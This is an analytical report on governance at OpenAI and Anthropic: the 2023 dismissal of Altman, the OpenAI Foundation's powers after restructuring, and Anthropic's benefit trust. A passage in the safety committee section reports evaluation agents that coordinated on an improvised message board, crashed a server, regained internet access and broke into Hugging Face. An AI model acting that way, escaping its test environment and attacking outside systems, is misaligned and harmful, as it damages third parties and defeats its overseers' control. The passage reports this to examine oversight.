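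McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers. She said the structure she joined in 2018 was meant to withstand investor pressure but depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By 2023 she and her colleagues doubted they could trust what the chief executive told them. If she is right, the board had lost much of its practical power long before the dismissal.

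Sutskever confirmed that his memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He testified that this behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite". She said he had undermined her and sometimes been deceptive. Yet she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully, because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

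None of these witnesses is neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, Sutskever and Murati now run competing companies, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Murati's evidence against Altman is probably the most persuasive because she opposed the dismissal and so had no need to justify it.

### What the law firm found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, in March 2024, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence.

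According to the summary published by OpenAI, the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even if the chief executive has done nothing that requires dismissal.

WilmerHale was more critical of the process. It found that the directors had rushed the decision without giving important stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It also found that they hadn't realised the dismissal would "destabilize" the company, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith. He said its concerns weren't about product safety or security, the company's finances, or statements to customers and business partners, according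 to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

That last point offers limited reassurance, because directors who couldn't rely on what Altman told them couldn't be sure the products were safe. In a statement responding to the review, Toner and McCauley said that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman*, 2024).

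David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, took a similar view at the trial. He said a nonprofit's board can properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission, and shouldn't accept incomplete or unreliable information from that person. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinions on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, so his testimony is useful for understanding what directors ought to do but not what Altman did.

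### Altman's answers

Altman denied the central accusation, telling the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings". When Molo listed the four witnesses who said Altman had lied to them or misled them, Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. He called the dismissal "an incredible betrayal" and said he had returned because he cared about the mission and the people.

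Altman was less certain in private, if the New Yorker's account is right. On a call after his dismissal, the directors asked him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and people on the call remember him saying, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't recall the remark but hasn't denied it. The jury did not have to decide whether he had been honest with the board, because it rejected Musk's claims as filed too late.

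Altman largely agrees with his critics about control. Molo played a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman discussed whether one person should control AGI. Altman said that the directors had the legal power to dismiss him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure". This is an unusual concession for a chief executive to make, since he benefited from the failure. Altman's lawyer then had him explain to the jury that the board had, technically, both dismissed and rehired him.

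### Why the board lost

The most pessimistic explanation is that a nonprofit can't control a company that relies on investors' money and on employees who own shares. This is close to what Fried and Reiter call the standard critique of mission guardians. It fits the outcome well, since the independent directors gave up while they still had three of four votes, much as Ben & Jerry's directors lost to an owner that ran the company's operations. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft would have had the same financial interests whoever sat on the board.

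Microsoft's first public response was to support Murati, and Nadella then spent time asking for the board's reasons. He may only have been calming Microsoft's customers, but if he was open to persuasion on Friday, the board wasn't bound to lose.

Another explanation is that the directors had a workable power and used it badly. They could justify secrecy before the vote, but much less easily once Altman was out. They had 52 pages of evidence and didn't show enough of it to satisfy Murati, Shear or Nadella. They may have feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect the people who had complained. Even so, they could have agreed on a summary beforehand, made sure an interim chief executive would defend the decision, and called Nadella within minutes of the vote.

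Griffin views the staff more favourably. She argues that employees have done far more than anyone else to hold OpenAI to account, because they understand the technology and are the first to see misconduct, and she would let them control the board. The directors answered to nobody, so only the staff could have stopped them if they had made a terrible mistake. A vote by nearly all the staff also has some claim to legitimacy that a vote by four directors lacks.

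But most of the staff hadn't seen the evidence, and they had a lot of money at stake. Sutskever's signature shows that people could sign even if they believed Altman was a persistent liar. The same employees have had much less success restraining management. Rosie Campbell worked on a team that studied the risks of AGI, including concentrated power. She testified that she left after hearing in late 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve the team. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also dismissed three outspoken safety researchers in 2026, for reasons the two sides dispute. Staff seem to be a strong check when nearly all of them want the same thing, and in 2023 a shared financial interest helped to unite them.

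The board probably lost within five days because it handled the dismissal badly, and it couldn't recover from its mistakes because OpenAI depended on its staff and Microsoft. A conventional company can survive a clumsy dismissal more easily, because its employees rarely have another employer offering to hire them all. It is still uncertain whether a well-prepared board would have won.

Some of the missing evidence probably exists. The times at which people signed the letter would help, because signatures from before Microsoft's offer are better evidence of real anger at the board than later ones. So would comparing how many employees with large shareholdings signed with how many recent hires with small ones did. If both groups signed at the same rate, money was a weaker motive than it appears. Microsoft's internal messages from the first two days could show whether it planned to bring Altman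 back before it knew that the board wouldn't explain itself. Former employees who have since read the evidence against Altman could say, anonymously, whether they would sign again.

None of that would settle whether a nonprofit board can win such a fight. Settling it would require another board to dismiss a popular chief executive after preparing a successor, briefing its main funder and publishing its reasons. If the staff and investors still forced the board to reverse its decision, the argument that a better-prepared board could win would no longer be convincing.

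## OpenAI since 2025: what the nonprofit can still decide

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal authority over the company, but its directors still couldn't make their dismissal of the chief executive last. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has less authority than it did then. Since October 2025 it has chosen the company's directors and been able to stop a model's release on safety grounds, but it no longer manages the business. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be on both sides of any dispute between the two.

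### The plan to give up control

Investors had strong reasons to want a new structure. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless the company became a more traditional business with no cap on profits, according to The Fletcher School. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, later put in $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed.

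In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's powers over the company, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which a former OpenAI employee wrote with campaigners from two advocacy groups.

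The plan would also have ended most outside supervision, because state attorneys general supervise charities and have authority over OpenAI's business only because the nonprofit controls it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also examined the plan.

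### Musk's bid and the special votes

In February 2025 Musk, who had left OpenAI's board seven years earlier, made an unsolicited takeover bid. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was still planning to spin out the nonprofit at the time. The bid exposed a weakness in that plan, because anyone who buys enough ordinary shares can choose the board if those shares carry the votes for directors.

That month OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special powers over the company's board, according to a Financial Times report that Not For Private Gain cites. The newspaper suggested that OpenAI might want these powers to fend off an unsolicited bid, and noted that companies commonly use such powers to entrench their founders.

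Musk's bid failed, but OpenAI adopted special votes of this kind eight months later. They stop Musk, Microsoft and SoftBank from buying control. Who sits on the nonprofit's board determines whether the votes protect the mission or just the people already in charge. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the nonprofit's directors are loyal to the company, the votes mainly strengthen them against large shareholders.

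### How the attorneys general changed the plan

In April 2025, former employees and other critics criticized the December plan in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is different from building AGI. If they are right, OpenAI can't justify giving up nonprofit control just by showing that a conventional company would raise more money to build AGI.

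A separate coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta the same month. OpenAI conceded the main point on 5 May, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company, after what Delaware calls "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, still accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

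OpenAI also told Bonta that many potential investors had stayed away because of its unusual governance. Obsolete points out that this is hard to reconcile with an earlier report that investors wanted to buy more of one funding round than OpenAI was selling. SoftBank's finance chief said of the revised plan that, from the company's perspective, "nothing has really changed." SoftBank had $30 billion at stake and evidently didn't expect nonprofit control to cost it much.

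A week later, Not For Private Gain pointed out a gap in the revised plan. Even if the nonprofit chose the company's directors, the law would still determine their duties. The old company's operating agreement put the mission first, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance the mission against shareholders' returns, unless the charter says otherwise.

The attorneys general obtained a partial fix. The charter of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. On everything else, including lobbying, they can balance the mission against those interests.

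Jennings and Bonta then declined to object, and the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. OpenAI had made 20 concessions, some weaker than they sound. For instance, the company has to publish the OpenAI Charter, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. But that promise isn't in the certificate of incorporation, so it doesn't legally bind the company.

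Critics also complained about the wording of the mission. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. The change probably matters less than the rule on safety decisions, which applies whatever wording OpenAI uses in public.

### Who owns the shares

OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the shareholdings at closing. In March 2026 the company raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which diluted the existing holders. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates the Foundation's stake after that round, assuming all the money bought new shares. The other figures in the last column are based on the same assumption, and on the assumption that Microsoft bought none of the new shares.

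| Holder | 28 October 2025 | After March 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, worth about $130 billion | 22.3%, worth about $190 billion |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% | about 23% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | about 55% |

OpenAI doesn't list a separate stake for Altman or for the staff as a group. According to Not For Private Gain, he does have investments in companies that supply or work with OpenAI, such as Helion Energy.

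In 2023 the nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the equity, but it was entitled to all profits above the investors' caps. The Foundation gave up that valuable claim in exchange for ordinary shares and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant rewards speed, and that this could bias the people who decide whether a model is safe to release.

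### The Foundation's powers

The Foundation's main powers come from its Class N shares, which only it holds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes most of these powers. Not For Private Gain reports that the rule on removal by shareholders is in the company's certificate of incorporation. The published terms set no special majority for the Foundation's own decisions, so a simple majority of its directors is presumably enough.

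| Power | Vote it takes | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | The Foundation's board alone | Nobody without the Foundation's consent, and it must give California 21 days' notice first |
| Remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board; or two thirds of shareholders' votes, for up to a third of the directors in any 12 months | Nobody can weaken the Foundation's own right without its consent, with the same notice |
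| Block a new mission, a sale of the company or its material assets, most new shares with votes for directors, and changes that harm Class N | The company needs the Foundation's written approval | The Foundation has to approve any change that weakens this veto |
| Approve the company's safety and security actions, and halt releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, under a voting rule OpenAI hasn't published | The Foundation's board can change the committee's authority after notifying California; the approval right is in a contract with the company |
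| Obtain staff, technology and other support from the company | The Foundation's board has the last word on what it reasonably needs | The company can't end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent |

Shareholders would find it hard to use their power to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes. At closing, the other shareholders held 74% of the shares. If every share carries one vote, removing a director over the Foundation's objection would have taken about 90% of their votes, which would have been impossible if Microsoft had sided with the Foundation. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. Still, a director who often puts the mission ahead of returns knows that investors have some way to remove him.

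The weakest point is the Foundation itself, because its powers last only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and the California agreement lets its board decide whether to give them up. The 21 days' notice gives Bonta's office time to study a deal, with experts the Foundation has to pay for, but he can't veto it. To block a deal, he would have to go to court and argue, for example, that the directors had breached their duty to the mission.

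The agreement with California is harder to end because neither side can do so without the other's written consent. Both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court over a dispute, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*.

Compared with the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's largest loss of power is over AGI. OpenAI used to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology didn't extend to it, so the nonprofit's board could have refused to sell AGI at all. The Foundation can now intervene only by replacing the company's directors, unless the decision counts as a safety or security matter. OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a safety or security matter, so outsiders can only guess at the limits of the Foundation's most important power.

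### The same people on both boards

In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and nine of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The tenth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer and receives the same information as its directors.

The attorneys general gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to have a second director who serves only the Foundation. It has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He also joined the safety committee. California's terms refer to a "current" director, which could mean somebody already on the board in 2025, while Delaware's only require two directors who aren't on the company's board. An outsider with Christiano's expertise seems better for oversight than an existing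 director who gives up a seat on the company's board.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be on both sides of any dispute between the two. Suppose the company wants to release a model and the safety committee refuses. The company's managers can't overrule the committee, but the shared directors have enough votes on the Foundation's board to narrow the committee's authority. The board would have to notify California before making a material change to that authority, but the notice rule doesn't mention replacing the committee's ordinary members.

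OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The concern is reasonable, since two boards with different members could deadlock, and outsiders can be badly informed, as Toner was about the release of ChatGPT. Directors who also sit on the company's board should at least know its plans.

But being well informed doesn't make a director independent. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors in place in early September as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, whose companies are also customers, joined both boards in July 2026.

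A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides which relationships compromise a director's judgement. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide.

### Could this board dismiss Altman?

The company's board, rather than the Foundation's, now appoints and dismisses the chief executive. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, found that the company had adopted a new rule on dismissal in October 2025. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that the rule requires the votes of two thirds of the directors who aren't employees. Under the old structure, a majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

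The company's board had eight such directors after July 2026, so dismissing Altman takes six votes, and he needs only three to keep his job. In 2023 he would have needed one more vote than he had.

The Foundation could get around this rule. If four of the eight wanted to dismiss Altman, they would be two votes short on the company's board. But with Kolter and Christiano, they would have six of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board, which should be enough to replace two of Altman's supporters on the company's board with people who would vote against him. This would be far more aggressive than the 2023 dismissal, and staff and investors would have more warning.

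Few observers expect anything like this. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) sees little chance of another dramatic dismissal and thinks the current directors put more pressure on the company to deliver returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, regardless of what the nonprofit formally controls.

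These are judgements about people, and the legal terms can't disprove them. OpenAI responds in *Built to benefit everyone* that it has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". This is the company's own assessment, and a rather modest claim if its rivals' arrangements are weak.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, says she obtained a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security" and that she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, will hold OpenAI to it. Company executives have to be available to Bonta every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. Not For Private Gain concedes that this could produce more supervision in practice than the old structure did, because the attorneys general had the power to supervise OpenAI before but held no regular meetings with it. Nothing about what happens in these meetings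 is public, so outsiders can't tell how hard the two offices are pressing the company.

### What the safety committee did

The best evidence that the Foundation restrains the company comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. But the dates of the delays and the reasons for them aren't public, and a company can accept a short delay much more easily than one that lets a competitor launch first.

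The Hugging Face attack in July was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction:

- In May an OpenAI team noticed that agents from separate tests were communicating on an improvised message board, but didn't understand the significance.
- On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.
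- The agents then regained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI's employees made these decisions, and it isn't known whether they told the committee about the earlier incidents. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

A veto over releases would not have helped here because OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee's authority extends to safety in model development, so it may be able to stop an evaluation or a training run. Whether it can depends on a contract between the Foundation and the company and on a September 2024 board resolution, neither of which OpenAI has made public.

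In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Altman said the company acted because the models' capabilities were advancing so quickly, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Under new rules, the company also expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Neither account describes the Foundation or its committee as taking part in the August decision.

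So the August pause is evidence that OpenAI's managers will accept significant costs and delays for safety, at least after a public embarrassment. It is much weaker evidence of nonprofit control because, as far as outsiders know, the committee didn't have to overrule anybody. Likewise, OpenAI's September pause and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would show that the nonprofit has power if the committee ordered them, or if managers acted because they expected such an order.

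The company's written rules don't help settle this. In September 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it decides whether a model is safe to release, still dated from April 2025 and didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model reached a critical level of capability, and had promised an update in August, but it classified Astra as critical in cybersecurity without having made one.

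The committee may also lack the means to overrule anyone. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have any staff of their own. At the trial Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Yet the Foundation can demand the staff it reasonably needs from the company, free of charge, and the Foundation's view prevails if the two disagree. So if the committee is short of staff, the Foundation's directors have either not asked for more or not insisted on getting them.

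OpenAI could easily clear up much of this. It must publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission, with the first due around late October 2026. If that report included a dated list of the committee's interventions, readers could see whether the committee asked for a pause before Altman announced one.

### The planned stock listing

Altman said in October 2025 that a stock market listing was "the most likely path" for the new company because it would need so much capital, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a listing. It hadn't decided when to list and said "it may be a while", according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner.

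Musk's lawsuit had been the main legal threat to these plans. He had asked the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*, note that a win for him could have shaken up the leadership just before the listing. The court rejected his claims because he filed them too late, so the structure stands unless an appeal changes that.

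If the Foundation keeps its Class N shares after a listing, investors still won't be able to elect directors. OpenAI would then probably be a controlled company, like Anthropic, and face looser exchange rules. The attorneys general's terms would partly make up for this by requiring an independent majority on the company's board and fully independent audit, pay and nominating committees.

A stock market listing would gradually weaken the Foundation's ability to block the removal of directors, because each sale of new shares reduces its percentage stake. At the stake estimated for March 2026, removing a director whom the Foundation supports would take about 86% of the other shareholders' votes. If the stake fell to 10%, it would take about 74%. Those seeking the removal would still have to persuade Microsoft and many others, and the Foundation would still name the replacement.

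The safety committee's approval right is less certain to survive a listing, because it comes from a contract and not from the shares. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the right will continue. Investors also have reason to want this confirmed, because the committee could halt a release they expect to bring in revenue.

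## Anthropic's trust: outsiders who elect most of the board

Nine of the eleven directors of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI also sit on the company's board. Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2021, gave a similar job to outsiders, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. They have no seats on Anthropic's board and no financial stake in the company, but they elect a majority of its directors and can remove them. The trustees have few other powers and were slow to use this one. The directors they chose did not become a majority until April 2026, and they lost that majority the following month when one of them resigned.

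### A share that only elects directors

In 2021, its first year, Anthropic wrote a precursor to the trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the documents for its funding round. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, and the company redesigned it in the meantime. When Anthropic closed another round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold.

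Class T stock lets its holder elect and remove certain directors. The stock has no economic rights and generally no vote on other shareholder business, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. The trust therefore cannot vote when shareholders decide on a merger, and the founders' separate share gives them 50.1% of the votes in that decision.

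The trust is a purpose trust, meaning it serves a stated purpose instead of particular people. It shares the company's purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. But this doesn't require the trustees to put safety first. They must ensure that Anthropic strikes much the same balance as any public benefit corporation, with no special rule for safety and security issues like the one in OpenAI's charter.

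### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. According to Morley and colleagues, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment, but the trustees make the decision. Each term lasts one year, so a trustee needs the support of the others every year to stay. This makes it easy for them to drop a colleague for being ineffective or for being difficult.

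The first trustees, whom Anthropic announced in 2023, were:

- Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, as chair
- Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation
- Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a charity

Matheny left that December. Christiano left in April 2024 and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Later in 2024, a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* complained that the trust had not replaced either of them. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in June 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined in January 2026. By late July 2026 the trust had also appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, according to Anthropic.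 Shah was still the chair in October.

The trustees are experienced, but few of them are experts on AI. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The trustees don't need to understand how a model is trained to notice that a chief executive is misleading the board, but they would need good advice to judge whether a safety test was adequate.

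An agreement with Anthropic does give the trustees the right to ask for that advice, along with any other information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The right is useful, but trustees have to know that something exists before they can ask about it.

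### From one director to a majority

The trust was designed to gain power in stages, electing one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a young company often works best with simple governance, and that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an experimental structure. It promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any case.

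The charter turned this into a formula. The last step would come on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Anthropic raised money quickly enough that the fundraising date came first. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blogger's analysis of the charter as it stood in 2024, dates the second seat to July 2024 and the third to November 2024.

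The trust took much longer to elect directors than to gain the right to elect them. It planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce the election of Jay Kreps until May 2024. The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

| Date | Event | Directors the trust had chosen |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Kreps joins the board | 1 |
| November 2024 | The trust gains the right to elect three of five directors | 1 |
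| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins | 3 of 6 |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |
| 7 October 2026 | Kreps's seat is still empty | 3 of 6 |

The trust's appointees therefore first formed a majority on 14 April 2026. Anthropic kept its 2023 promise a year before the final deadline, but about 17 months after the trust had gained the right to a majority. This count assumes that the trust chose Liddell. loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Anthropic's announcement of his appointment didn't say who had chosen him. loops attributes the choice to the trust by elimination, since other shareholders had already filled the remaining seats.

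The other three directors are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

Anthropic's registration statement promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, meaning all the seats that exist, whether or not they are filled. The trust therefore keeps its majority while one of its seats is empty, even though it has chosen only half of the sitting directors. In a tie, loops reports, the chief executive has the deciding vote, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the three directors chosen by the trust wanted to hold a model back and the other three wanted to release it, Amodei would decide. The trustees can change this at any time by filling the empty seat.

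### What the trust cannot do

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic says in its registration statement that the trust and its trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors, but they can't order it to run a safety test, stop a training run or withdraw a model. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

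The trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The board would have to do it, which takes four votes when all seven seats are filled. If the Amodeis and Razavi were opposed, all four of the trust's directors would have to agree, though the trustees could replace any who refused. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the vote would split three to three and fail, even if Dario Amodei's conflict of interest prevented him from breaking the tie.

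A determined trust could complete these steps quickly, and the founders couldn't use their votes to remove the directors it had elected. The outcome would then depend on who had practical control of the company. OpenAI's board also had the votes to dismiss its chief executive, but it lost when the staff and Microsoft opposed it. Anthropic has never had a comparable conflict, so nobody knows whether its employees would accept such a decision from trustees most of them have probably never met.

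The trust must receive advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to loops. AI Lab Watch found that the 2024 charter required five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the voting power. That gives the trustees enough time to call their directors, but little time to find and elect new ones if the existing directors support the deal.

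### How shareholders could override the trust in 2024

Anthropic gave shareholders a "failsafe", a way to change the trust without the trustees' consent. In 2023 it said only that using the failsafe required "sufficiently large supermajorities" of shareholders, and that these would get larger as the trust gained power. Anthropic included the failsafe because it didn't know whether its experiment would work. Trustees who answer to nobody could damage the company, and investors wanted a remedy.

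AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the state of Delaware in 2024 and published the thresholds. Shareholders could approve a change either class by class, which required all three approvals in the first three rows of the table, or by a single large majority of all votes. The count left out the trust's own shares and any non-voting preferred stock.

| Approval needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
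|---|---|---|
| Founders' voting common shares | more than half | 75% |
| Preferred shares from the first funding round | more than half | 50% |
| Other preferred shares with votes | more than half | 75% |
| Or all votes counted together | 75% | 85% |

The often-quoted figure of 85% is correct, but it applies to only one of the two routes. The class-by-class route could succeed with less than 85% of the total, but it required three quarters of the founders' shares, which gave the founders a veto. Investors acting against the founders would therefore have needed the 85%, which they could reach only if the founders had 15% of the votes or less.

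Either way, 75% of the directors also had to approve a change to the trust's rights in the charter. This protects the trust better than the shareholder thresholds do. On a board of seven, 75% means six votes, so any two of the trust's four directors can block an amendment. Two could also block one on the original board of five, where an amendment needed four votes and the trust would eventually have three directors. If the trustees feared that their directors would give in, they could replace them before the vote.

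This second requirement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of a change that needs only shareholders' approval. AI Lab Watch suggested that Anthropic may have been describing the trust agreement, the private contract that governs the trust, rather than the charter. Morley and colleagues, who helped write both documents, say that a single set of procedures applies to both. If the trust agreement were easier to amend, shareholders could change who controls the Class T stock, or what the trustees may do with it, without changing the stock itself.

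### The override after the stock listing

Anthropic amended its charter in September and planned a further set of share classes for its Nasdaq listing on 19 November 2026. The people who can vote on the trust have therefore changed, and the 2024 thresholds are a poor guide to the listed company.

In the September charter, loops found no provision that would let other shareholders override the trust. Class T stock can become ordinary stock only if the trust agrees and several classes of shareholders approve by large majorities. Any power to dissolve the trust would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published by early October. This may be less of a change than it seems, because AI Lab Watch had noticed a similar rule in 2024. It read the rule as making Class T permanent unless the trust gave it up, but thought this reading "seems crazy" and suspected a misunderstanding.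 Neither writer claims to be a corporate lawyer.

Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would vote through a new class of shares, Class E, which has no financial value and carries votes only on certain limited matters. They receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic has also planned for Class T stock ceasing to exist or passing to someone outside its mission, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, and says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change."

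If Mowshowitz is right, the override has moved from investors towards insiders. The same would be true if the old 85% rule still applied and counted the founders' share. Once that share has 50.1% of the general vote, everyone else has only 49.9%, so nobody could override the trust without the founders. To override it, the founders would need about 70% of the remaining votes.

This answers an early worry that Amazon and Google might own enough of Anthropic to vote to abolish the trust. Strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which ordinarily have no vote. But the founders might have a different reason from investors to remove the trust. Investors might do it because the trust cost them money, while the founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the trust's directors are there to supervise. The main protection would then be the consent of employees, who work for the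 founders.

The trust kept its power over the board in the move to a public listing. According to Financial Express, the revised prospectus still gives the trust the right to elect and remove most of the directors, and says the trust should have five independent trustees.

### The safety policy that dropped a promise to pause

So far the trust's only visible actions have been appointments. The clearest chance to see whether it affects anything else came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development if it didn't have adequate safety measures. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the new version removed the commitment to pause alone. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over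 its competitors.

The trust was created for this kind of decision. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the trustees to concentrate on long-range questions and not to intervene in everyday business. Its example was making sure that the company's leaders were motivated to evaluate models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else.

Under earlier versions of the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trust. The trustees could object to a change but not veto it. It isn't clear what they advised in February or how much their advice influenced the board. The trust's appointees were then at most half of the board, because Narasimhan didn't join until April. On their own, they could have tied a vote on keeping the old promise, but not won it.

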